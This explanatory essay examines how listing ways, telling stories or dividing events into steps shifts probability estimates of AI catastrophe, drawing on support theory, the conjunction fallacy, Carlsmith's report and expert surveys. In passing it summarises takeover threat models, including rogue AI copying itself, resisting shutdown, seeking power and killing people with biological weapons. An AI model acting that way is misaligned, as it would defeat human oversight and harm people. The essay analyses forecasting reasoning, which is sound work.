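The rise varied by outcome and by expert. According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that imagining a scenario raised its judged probability more when it involved a change than when it described the status quo. The effect was larger among specialists than among well-informed people from other fields, and larger among foxes than among hedgehogs. The total also grew as the scenarios became more detailed.

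Scaling the answers back to 100% would not undo the effect of the exercise, because scenarios of change gained most. Suppose an expert first gives the status quo 70% and three kinds of change 10% each. If the exercise raises the status quo to 80% and each kind of change to 26%, the total is 158%. Dividing every figure by 1.58 brings the total back to 100%, but the status quo falls from 70% to 51% and change rises from 30% to 49%.

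According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, foxes became less accurate after considering the scenarios, while hedgehogs stayed as accurate as before, mostly because they dismissed scenarios that did not fit their theories. When both groups learned that their probabilities did not add up to 1, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved toward the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

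Specialists were affected more than outsiders, perhaps because they could use their knowledge to make a story about Canada's breakup convincing. They know which provinces have grievances and which politicians might exploit them. An outsider has less material, and may find the breakup as hard to picture as an inflamed liver. In the fault-tree experiments, where mechanics did better than students, mechanics used their knowledge to think of what the diagram had left out.

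The loss of accuracy is less certain than the excess over 100%. Totals of 158% would have been wrong whatever happened, but the evidence for a loss of accuracy, which LeCompte describes as limited, depends on the outcomes of a few cases. The exercise raised probabilities for dramatic changes that did not occur. Quebec rejected independence by only about one percentage point in a 1995 referendum, and a slightly different vote might have made some of the raised probabilities look accurate.

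Imagining outcomes can also improve people's judgments. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes 2021 research by Sinclair and colleagues, in which people judged the risks of the pandemic better after an exercise that paired facts with imagined consequences. The facts gave people a figure to check their impressions against, which an expert who makes up a story about Alberta doesn't have.

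### Where support theory applies

Support theory's formula can describe all these results, since anything that makes a hypothesis seem stronger can count as support. Suppose a student gives Carter and Ford a support of 5 each, and so gives Carter a 50% chance. After imagining Carter's victory, the student says 60%. Carter's support may have risen to 7.5, since 7.5/(7.5 + 5) is 60%, or Ford's may have fallen to about 3.3, since 5/(5 + 3.3) is also about 60%. We can't tell which happened from the probability alone. The firefighter students' written reasons suggest that both changes happened in that study.

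The formula is more useful for explaining the judgments of Tetlock's experts. If four possible futures each have a support of 1, an expert who weighs them all fully gives each one 25%. If the exercise doubles the support for all four and the expert still weighs them fully, each gets 2/(2 + 6), or 25% again. Making every future more vivid would not push the total above 100% unless the expert also discounted the other futures when judging each one. With a discounting weight of 0.5, each future gets 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, and the total is 160%, about what Tetlock found.

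The theory thus links Koehler's 1991 account to the enhancement effect, which he and his colleagues later explained by saying that people discount the alternatives more heavily when the evidence is strong. A good story could have the same effect as strong evidence. However, the experts' probabilities may have added up to more than 100% even without the stories, because the exercise also split a broad possibility into specific ones. We can't tell from Tetlock's totals how much of the excess came from listing more futures and how much came from imagining each one in detail.

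The other part of support theory, the inequality, does not apply to most of these experiments. Carroll's students, for example, all judged the same event under the same description, so there was nothing to unpack. A story does not unpack an event either, because it does not list the event's parts. "Quebec secedes, and then Alberta leaves" requires both things to happen, so it describes only one of the ways Canada could break up. Judging that story more probable than the breakup itself would be an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda problem.

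For the same reason, the inequality could not have predicted that imagining an inflamed liver would make the disease seem less likely. The sampling model of Dasgupta and colleagues explains this result better, if people start from the outcome they have just imagined and soon abandon an improbable one. But in that model the influence of the starting point fades, so it does not easily explain why Anderson's participants remained more confident a week later.

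## Three ways of adding detail to an AI catastrophe

Writers can add detail to a description of an AI catastrophe by listing several ways it could happen, telling the story of one of them, or dividing it into steps that would all have to happen. These methods affect people's probability estimates differently, but people arguing about AI risk often confuse them.

### Lists of ways it could happen

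Suppose someone gives an AI catastrophe a support of 1 and its absence a support of 9. The judged probability of a catastrophe is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, by support theory's formula. Suppose also that listing ways a catastrophe could happen raises its support from 1 to 2, and that listing ways to avoid one raises the support for its absence from 9 to 15.

| What the person reads | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
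|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Ways it could happen | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| Ways to avoid it | 1 | 15 | 6% |
| Both lists | 2 | 15 | 12% |

The person has the same evidence about AI in every row, yet the highest answer is almost three times the lowest. Reading both lists doesn't bring the answer back to 10%, because one list increases support for its side proportionally more than the other does.

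Real lists often concentrate on one side. In September 2026, after researchers at the AI company Anthropic warned that AI might kill everyone, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described how this could happen. People might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, or a rogue system might attack infrastructure, copy itself, resist shutdown or help build a more powerful successor. The article mentions kill switches and other safeguards only briefly, near the end. A reader who had never thought about biological weapons would learn something from the article, so a higher estimate afterwards would not necessarily be a mistake.

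Adding up the items is riskier. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how someone can make almost any event look likely by dividing it into many separate ways it could happen, overestimating each one slightly, and adding the results. If ten ways have a true probability of 1% each and someone judges each at 3%, the total rises from 10% to 30%. The sum is also too high if the ways overlap, since a takeover that involves both hacking and a biological weapon would count twice.

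The post concedes that people rarely do this sum. More often they just say that things could go wrong in many ways, and leave the reader to estimate the total. Hill's search planners didn't add up their answers for the lost hunter's escape routes either.

### A story about one path

*AI 2027* is probably the best-known detailed scenario of an AI catastrophe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as AI systems take over its research, China steals one of them, and a later system starts to pursue its own goals. In one ending, the race with China continues and the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

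Each added detail can only lower the probability of the story. If an AI catastrophe has a probability of 10%, a catastrophe that follows a Chinese theft might have a probability of 3%, and one that also happens in 2030 might have 0.5%. After dozens of details, the probability of the exact story is tiny. *AI 2027* shares this weakness with every equally detailed story, including one in which everything goes well and an accurate account of what will happen.

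Readers may nevertheless find a detailed story more probable than a bare statement of its outcome. This is the conjunction fallacy, the error in the Linda problem, and Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, also tested it on forecasts. In April 1982 they asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia to estimate the probability of events in the following year. One group gave an average of 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group gave an average of 3.1% for a California earthquake causing a flood that deadly, although any such flood would also be a flood in North America.

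Professionals made the same error. At a forecasting conference in Istanbul that July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them analysts. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave a 0.47% chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations.

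A detail seems to raise a story's judged probability most when it supplies a cause that readers would not have thought of themselves. The forecasters put a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the same fall with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. The increase was smaller than for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of higher prices. They also asked students about Mr. P., a secretive importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. When the students read that Mr. P. had killed one of his employees, 23% ranked this as more likely than that he was a drug addict. Among students who read that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% ranked the killing as more likely. Many people who hear that AI might kill everyone may wonder why it would, and a scenario like *AI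 2027* gives them a motive.

Adding a cause to a description raises its judged probability more when the cause is connected to the effect. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man being over 55, only 29% made the same error. They think people first judge how likely the effect would be if the cause were present, then don't lower that figure enough to allow for the chance that the cause is absent. Suppose there is a 4% chance that AI systems secretly have their own goals and run the army, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do. The probability of that whole scenario is 2%, but a reader who starts from 50% could easily give a much higher figure.

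Asking for counts instead of percentages can make the error less common. In another version of the heart attack problem, 65% of students made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description. The rate fell to 11% when they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55.

A story can also raise the judged probability of catastrophe in general, just as imagining a Carter victory may have raised people's estimates of his chances. This alone breaks no rule of probability. For example, someone can consistently raise their estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 15% after reading *AI 2027* while giving its exact path less than 1%.

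Critics can make the opposite mistake of treating the improbability of one path as evidence against the whole event. If catastrophe has a probability of 10% and one path accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that, ruling out the path leaves about 9.9%. The probability falls much further only if the objection applies to many paths, for example if AI systems turn out to be unable to do research.

In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that a story in which something happens should only convince readers that it is possible. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could also stimulate the imagination and help set bounds on a probability, but they warned against using them as the main way of estimating one. One reason was the conjunction fallacy. Another was that scenarios make an outcome that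 follows from one series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome with many unlikely causes, such as the failure of a careful plan. If an AI company's safety plan could fail in a hundred unlikely ways, no single story will make its failure seem as probable as it is.

### Steps that all have to happen

Dividing an event into required steps usually makes it look less likely. The probability that all the steps happen is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second if the first has happened, and so on:

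P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

If each step has a probability of 80% given the steps before it, the probability that all of them happen is 26% for six steps and 7% for twelve. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 26% if catastrophe requires all six steps, but 74% if survival does. Someone who assigns 80% to every step can seem optimistic or pessimistic, depending on which outcome they divide into steps.

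The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first released in 2021. He estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and that this would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures.

| Premise, if all the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's probability |
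|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the power they could gain | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems people use do seek power in this way, and cause enormous damage | 65% |
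| This grows until almost all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Together these give about 5%. By May 2022, Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual figures can produce a difference of that size, because adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the overall estimate to 12%.

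Carlsmith pointed out several weaknesses in the method. When people judge a premise, they may not fully imagine that the earlier ones are true. They may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the total. And the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false, since someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. He therefore regarded his 5% as a lower bound, although he would have added only a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe.

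The number of premises is partly a choice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers similar ground but makes separate claims about whether AI systems will know that they are AI systems, whether they will develop goals that conflict with ours, and whether they will seek power. To see how much the division mattered, Carlsmith added an appendix with fewer premises, and another version that described things going well. But he did not think people should stop dividing arguments up. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he replied that an undivided claim can hide how many things it requires.

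### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known critic of this way of estimating probabilities. At first he called the problem the "unpacking fallacy" or the "conjunction fallacy fallacy". He thought that people who have heard of the conjunction fallacy can make any event look improbable, even one that has already happened, by breaking one path to it into a long series of steps. In support theory, "unpacking" means something different, and it usually makes an event seem more probable.

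Yudkowsky's main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's estimate, in August 2015, that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver named six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put his chance at 74%.

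Yudkowsky blamed three errors. People forget to estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages succeeded, or they adjust it too little for that assumption. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. And they prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones, so anyone who multiplies enough stages together can bring the overall probability close to zero. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that the last of Silver's six stages, a convention fight, was never needed because Trump won enough delegates to avoid it.

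An invented example shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, each of six steps toward catastrophe has a 95% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 65% chance. The chance of all six steps is the average of 74% (six steps at 95%) and 8% (six steps at 65%), which is 41%. Each step considered alone has an 80% chance, and multiplying six of these gives only 26%. If the first five steps have already happened, making AI safe is probably hard and the sixth step has a 91% chance, so someone who still says 80% has not learned enough from the first five.

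The same reasoning can make a pessimistic estimate too high. If survival needs the six steps, the probability of catastrophe is 59% instead of 74%. The post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying the probabilities of stages systematically underestimates the final probability. When the stages are steps to survival, this overestimates the probability of catastrophe.

Silver's forecast is weak evidence that the method usually fails. Yudkowsky chose it after it had begun to look wrong, and he accepted that a low probability in August 2015 might not have been crazy. His other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, which Yudkowsky called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

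Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that some steps are real bottlenecks. A frozen person can't be revived if society collapses, or if nobody invents the technology. He said he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and that the alternative routes he knew of were too unlikely to matter. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up. But he agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row, and admitted that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure.

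Kaufman also argued that businesses successfully use the method to estimate how many website visitors will become paying customers. This is better evidence for the arithmetic than for estimates of AI risk, because a business can count how many earlier visitors signed up and how many of those paid, whereas Carlsmith had no earlier cases to count.

Yudkowsky's criticism can apply to pessimists too. In *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue, a pessimist argues that two dozen things will change once AI systems become more powerful than people, and that human solutions won't all work the first time. The optimist answers that 24 steps with a 95% chance each multiply to only 29%. For a total of 90%, each step would need a chance of about 99.6%, which sounds absurdly confident. She compares this with a claim that no computer could learn to make pictures people like,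 because it would have to master hands, birds and color combinations separately. Computers did learn to make such pictures, because a system that succeeds at one of these tasks tends to succeed at the others.

One reader replied that the multiplication rule is still true, and jokingly called the belief that it is false the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy". The formula gives the right answer if the steps are necessary and the probabilities are properly conditional. The disagreement is over whether people can supply such probabilities.

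Bentham's Bulldog tried to. He named five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that conflict with ours, and gave each a probability on the assumption that the others had failed:

- People never build superintelligent AI agents (10%).
- Ordinary training makes them safe enough (70%).
- Researchers find better ways to make them safe (70%).
- A near miss frightens people into shutting them down (60%).
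- The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone (20%).

Multiplying the chances that each one fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He knew about Yudkowsky's warning and thought he had avoided the error by making the figures conditional.

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected that the five stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as a gradual loss of human power or a deliberate attack with AI. Bentham's Bulldog had counted deliberate misuse separately, at about 8%. Harms also objected to treating expert disagreement about a step as a reason to give it a moderate probability. Probabilities that seem reasonable for single steps can produce an extreme result when there are many steps. For example, someone who does this for every year of the next century and puts the chance of surviving each year at 99% gets a 63% probability of catastrophe within the century.

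Part of the dispute over Carlsmith's argument is about whether catastrophe or safety requires several steps. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk*, complained that the report focuses on what it would take to avoid a catastrophe rather than what it would take to reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. He thought this might lead readers to estimates that are too low. If lasting safety requires several successes, each additional requirement makes safety less likely. Another critic, in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, pointed out that a 5% chance of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed far too confident to that reader.

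### Ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes survival instead of catastrophe. It lists four ways humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI. Scientists may never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or humanity may ban it. If people do build it, its goals may keep it from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of the four chances of failure.

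| Outlook | No powerful AI | Ban | Safe goals | Detection | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Optimist about AI's goals | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Optimist about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The first four columns of figures show the chance that each kind of protection works if the earlier ones have failed. The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The gap looks much smaller when they state the same beliefs as chances of survival, which are about 34% and 99.99%.

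Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the probability of destruction is at least about 5%. Someone who gives the first two kinds of protection an 80% chance between them must give the last two at least a 75% chance between them to keep the probability of destruction at 5% or lower. But the conclusion depends on the list being nearly complete. If the moderate optimist adds "some other way to survive" and gives it a 20% chance, the estimate drops from 6.25% to 5%. If they give it a 50% chance, the estimate drops to about 3%. The paper allows for such a category but doesn't calculate its effect.

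Support theory predicts that listing ways to survive will make survival seem more likely. Cappelen and colleagues think that stories of destruction naturally seem speculative, and they hope that asking skeptics how humanity will survive will show that the skeptics' answers are speculative too. They raise serious objections to each of their four survival stories. A reader who finds all four weak may end up more worried than before, much as students thought Sarah less likely to hate some type of pet when the question named horses. Cappelen and colleagues did not test their list on readers, so it is unclear which effect is stronger.

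### A tree of possibilities

A tree combines lists with steps, because it multiplies along each branch and adds up the results. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes one that he and other participants in AI Safety Camp, a research program, built in 2026. Users choose a danger, such as human extinction, and divide possible futures into those where AI makes it more likely and those where it doesn't. If A is the first group, the total is

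P(danger) = P(A) × P(danger given A) + P(not A) × P(danger given not A)

Suppose someone gives A a 60% chance and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% with A and 1% without it, for a total of 12.4%. If they then divide A equally between futures in which the danger comes mainly from one AI and futures in which it comes from several, and keep the chance of catastrophe at 20% in both, the total stays at 12.4%. It changes only if the division makes them rethink the danger. If they raise the chance to 30% for the single-AI futures, for example, the total rises to 15.4%. A tree therefore avoids both the automatic fall in the estimate from adding steps and the overestimate from adding up overlapping ways a catastrophe could happen.

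Before building the tree, the group had not thought much about powerful AI systems that share human goals but make a terrible mistake. When they tried to separate the possible futures, they noticed they had been assuming that dangerous AI systems would want a catastrophe to happen. Afterwards they considered a catastrophe caused by a mistake "significantly more likely". Herrington compares this with climate change, which humans caused on their own planet despite being clever enough to reach the moon.

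This looks like noticing a possibility that a broader description had hidden, and it may well have been an improvement. But Herrington gives no figures from before or after, so we can't tell whether the new estimate for mistakes raised the group's total or they just moved probability from other branches.

The shape of a tree may also influence its users' estimates. The website's reset button sets every value to 50%, and people tend to stay near an equal split among the options they see. Danger from several AI systems is two divisions down the tree, so it starts at 25%. Danger that a single AI understands but does not expect to cause is four divisions down, so it starts at 6.25%.

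## How wording and exposure change stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

The best evidence on how wording affects estimates of AI catastrophe comes from a survey that randomly assigned AI researchers to different versions of a question. The evidence on whether arguments and scenarios change people's estimates is weaker, because most of it compares people's answers before and after a talk or article, often with no comparison group.

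### Four questions about extinction

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Each researcher got one of three questions about extinction. In the basic version, they estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the basic version.

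Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Number of answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
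| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" impact, as one of five options | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Extinction from losing control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general, because it is one form of it, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Support theory is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it, because its inequality compares an event with all its parts together, not with any single part. The result looks more like the conjunction fallacy, since the question about losing control specifies a cause.

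The doubling of the median also exaggerates the difference. Researchers tended to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them give 10% or more. For the basic version, 47% did so, compared with 51% for the version about control. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large a little less than one time in ten. The medians were also 5% for the basic version and 10% for the version about control in the 2022 survey, so the difference is probably real but small.

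The median answer was 5% for both the basic version and the 100-year version, but the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41% when the question set a time limit. This change is in the right direction, since extinction within 100 years is less probable than extinction at any time.

Some researchers may also have read "human inability to control" AI as something that will happen, and estimated only how likely it was to end in extinction. That probability could reasonably be higher. Whichever explanation is right, this is a wording effect but not unpacking, because none of the three versions lists ways that extinction could happen.

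The fourth question, which has five options, comes closer to unpacking. It names four alternatives to the bad outcome, while the basic version groups everything other than extinction together without naming any of it. Support theory predicts that naming the alternatives will make the bad outcome seem less likely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports an average of 9% for "extremely bad", compared with 16.2% for the basic version. "Extremely bad" is probably at least as broad a category as extinction or disempowerment, and the question assumed that the advanced machines would exist. Both should have raised the answers.

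Splitting probability equally over the options would also lower the estimate, because the bad outcome would get 1/5 instead of 1/2. But the medians were the same, so the difference in the averages came mainly from people with high estimates. When they had to make five numbers add up to 100%, they may have realized how little probability they had left for good outcomes.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes how a survey of researchers asked about extinction. One concern is that asking about extinction may suggest that it is a serious possibility. Katja Grace, the survey's main organizer, replies to several other criticisms in *FAQ* (2025). She points out that half the researchers answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before the survey mentioned extinction.

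Those researchers rated how concerning eleven scenarios were, including engineered viruses and a powerful AI with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. Because these researchers were chosen at random, comparing their later answers about extinction with those of the other respondents would test whether considering ways that AI could go wrong raises the estimate. The data are public. All these answers date from 2023, and many researchers may have changed their minds since. In October 2025, Grace wrote that the results of a 2024 survey were coming soon.

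Kauk gave the basic version of the question to 241 AI language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, twice the researchers' median. But the models' prompt, unlike the researchers' question, also described four possible causes of a catastrophe, with examples, and asked which was most likely. If lists affect language models as they affect people, this list may have raised the answers. Kauk used only one prompt, so it is impossible to tell whether it did. The models may also have repeated what people have written about AI risk, including the results of earlier surveys.

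### Tasks and occupations

A much larger difference appeared when the survey asked how soon AI would outperform people. One group of researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group estimated the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

This is odd because an occupation consists of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

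Unpacking could explain some of the difference between researchers' answers about tasks and about occupations. Before estimating the date for all occupations, researchers considered four of them (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They also named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. These steps may have reminded them of obstacles not mentioned in the question about tasks. For example, suppose a researcher gives "by 2060" a support of 6 and "not by 2060" a support of 4, so the probability of "by 2060" is 60%. If thinking about surgeons and other difficult jobs raises the support for "not by 2060" to 14, the probability of "by 2060" falls to 6/20, or 30%.

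Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap". Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who expected a war or a ban might have given later dates for occupations. In a preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) add that researchers may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. They may also have estimated when employers would start using the machines rather than when the machines could do the work. Asking about all occupations without first asking about particular jobs would show how much those earlier questions affect the answers.

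The survey also compared two ways of asking for the same forecast. Half the researchers gave the probability that machines would be able to do every task within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17. Unpacking doesn't explain the difference, because neither version lists obstacles or ways of succeeding. The numbers in the question may have served as anchors, with the mention of 50 years leading the first group to think of later dates.

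### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest effect. It asked college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100, and their median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw examples of other probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

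For extinction from any cause, the second answer is 750,000 times smaller than the first. Both questions described the event as a whole, so unpacking cannot be the reason. People are also unlikely to have changed their minds about the evidence that much, because by support theory's formula, the support for extinction relative to survival would have had to fall by a factor of almost 800,000.

The answer format and the examples changed at the same time. People usually hear percentages for fairly likely events, such as rain or an election result, and long odds for lotteries. The examples included a newborn's 1 in 10 million chance of becoming US president, which gave people a very low figure to start from. A fair comparison would show the same examples to people answering in percentages and to people answering in odds.

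In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute suggested that the format probably affected experts and experienced forecasters less than the public, because experts mostly had considered views already and experienced forecasters were more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change experts' answers by a factor of 750.

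Grace doubts that AI researchers who say 5% mean something tiny, because someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably say 0% or 1%. She also notes that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than those who had not. If thinking about unlikely events lowered estimates, she would expect theirs to be lower. But people who think a lot about AI don't necessarily compare its risks with unlikely events such as lightning strikes, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Her first argument is better, though it assumes that researchers were only rounding an estimate they already had.

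### A choice of three futures

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about three descriptions of AI in 2030, which it called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could outcompete any human programmer and develop new cures for cancer. The average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress.

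In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow (2025) objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress. The question had no option for AI that barely improved, and Yarrow worried that this would anchor respondents' answers. One of the report's authors replied that the panel had to choose the scenario "best matching" reality, so anyone expecting less than slow progress could still choose the slow scenario. The same author added that some experts thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, and that other questions in the survey covered a wider range of outcomes.

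The reply shows that the options covered every possibility, but adding another option could still change the answers. "Slow" is a packed description that includes everything from almost no progress to the scenario in the text. Support theory and partition dependence both suggest that if the institute listed "almost no progress" separately, the two slow options would together get more than 28%. The same effect appeared in the fault-tree experiments when branches were missing. The institute did not compare two versions of this question, so its results can't show whether the effect occurred here. The author said the institute was testing the effects of wording elsewhere in its surveys.

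Yarrow also pointed out that the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than giving probabilities. Yarrow compared this with asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. Someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% might answer 100%, because that is the single most likely result, or 51%, because that is the average of the possible results. The same belief could produce very different answers, depending on how people understood the question.

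The institute's report originally said that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In December 2025, the institute changed this to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Even one of the panel's forecasters admitted to misdescribing the question in the discussion. A published probability may therefore not be what people thought they were estimating, which is a separate problem from the effect of detail on judgment.

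### Before and after a talk

The clearest measurement of how an argument changes estimates comes from an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. He then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

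The question was the basic version from the AI researcher survey, with the added assumption that AI companies would face little outside interference. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". With each range counted as its midpoint, the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

| How much people had heard about the arguments | People | Raised their answer | Lowered it | Average change |
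|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The question's wording was the same both times, so the change is evidence of persuasion, not of unpacking in the question. Newcomers' answers changed most, as expected if they had the most to learn. Little can be concluded from the experts' figures, because only two of the ten changed their answers. People rated their own familiarity with the topic after the talk, when some may have realized how much or how little they knew.

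Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people who spent the same hour at a talk on another subject. Some of the audience may have raised their answers because they knew what the speaker believed, although the poll was anonymous. Others may have changed their minds just from thinking about the question for an hour. About 180 people attended, and those who answered both times may have differed from the rest. The audience was also unusual, since its members had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

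The seven ranges also make changes in opinion hard to measure. A move from 59% to 61% crosses into the next range and counts as a rise of 20 points, while a move from 41% to 59% counts as no change. The ranges may have raised the starting figures too. Choosing ranges at random would give an average of 50%, almost the same as the audience's average before the talk. The audience surely did not answer at random, but any tendency to split probability equally among the options would have pulled their answers toward 50%. AI researchers typed in their own numbers, so the gap between their median of 5% and the audience's median of about 50% is not only a difference of opinion.

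People's confidence in their answers also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and those who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But the explanation bias could also make people more confident even if they learned nothing.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) also compared answers before and after, with 97 Americans who read excerpts from three articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence on whether they worried more about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

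Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after, but they asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control each time, so some of the change in views on testing may come from the change in questions. They also did not ask for probabilities, and a reader could come to dislike AI without thinking extinction more likely.

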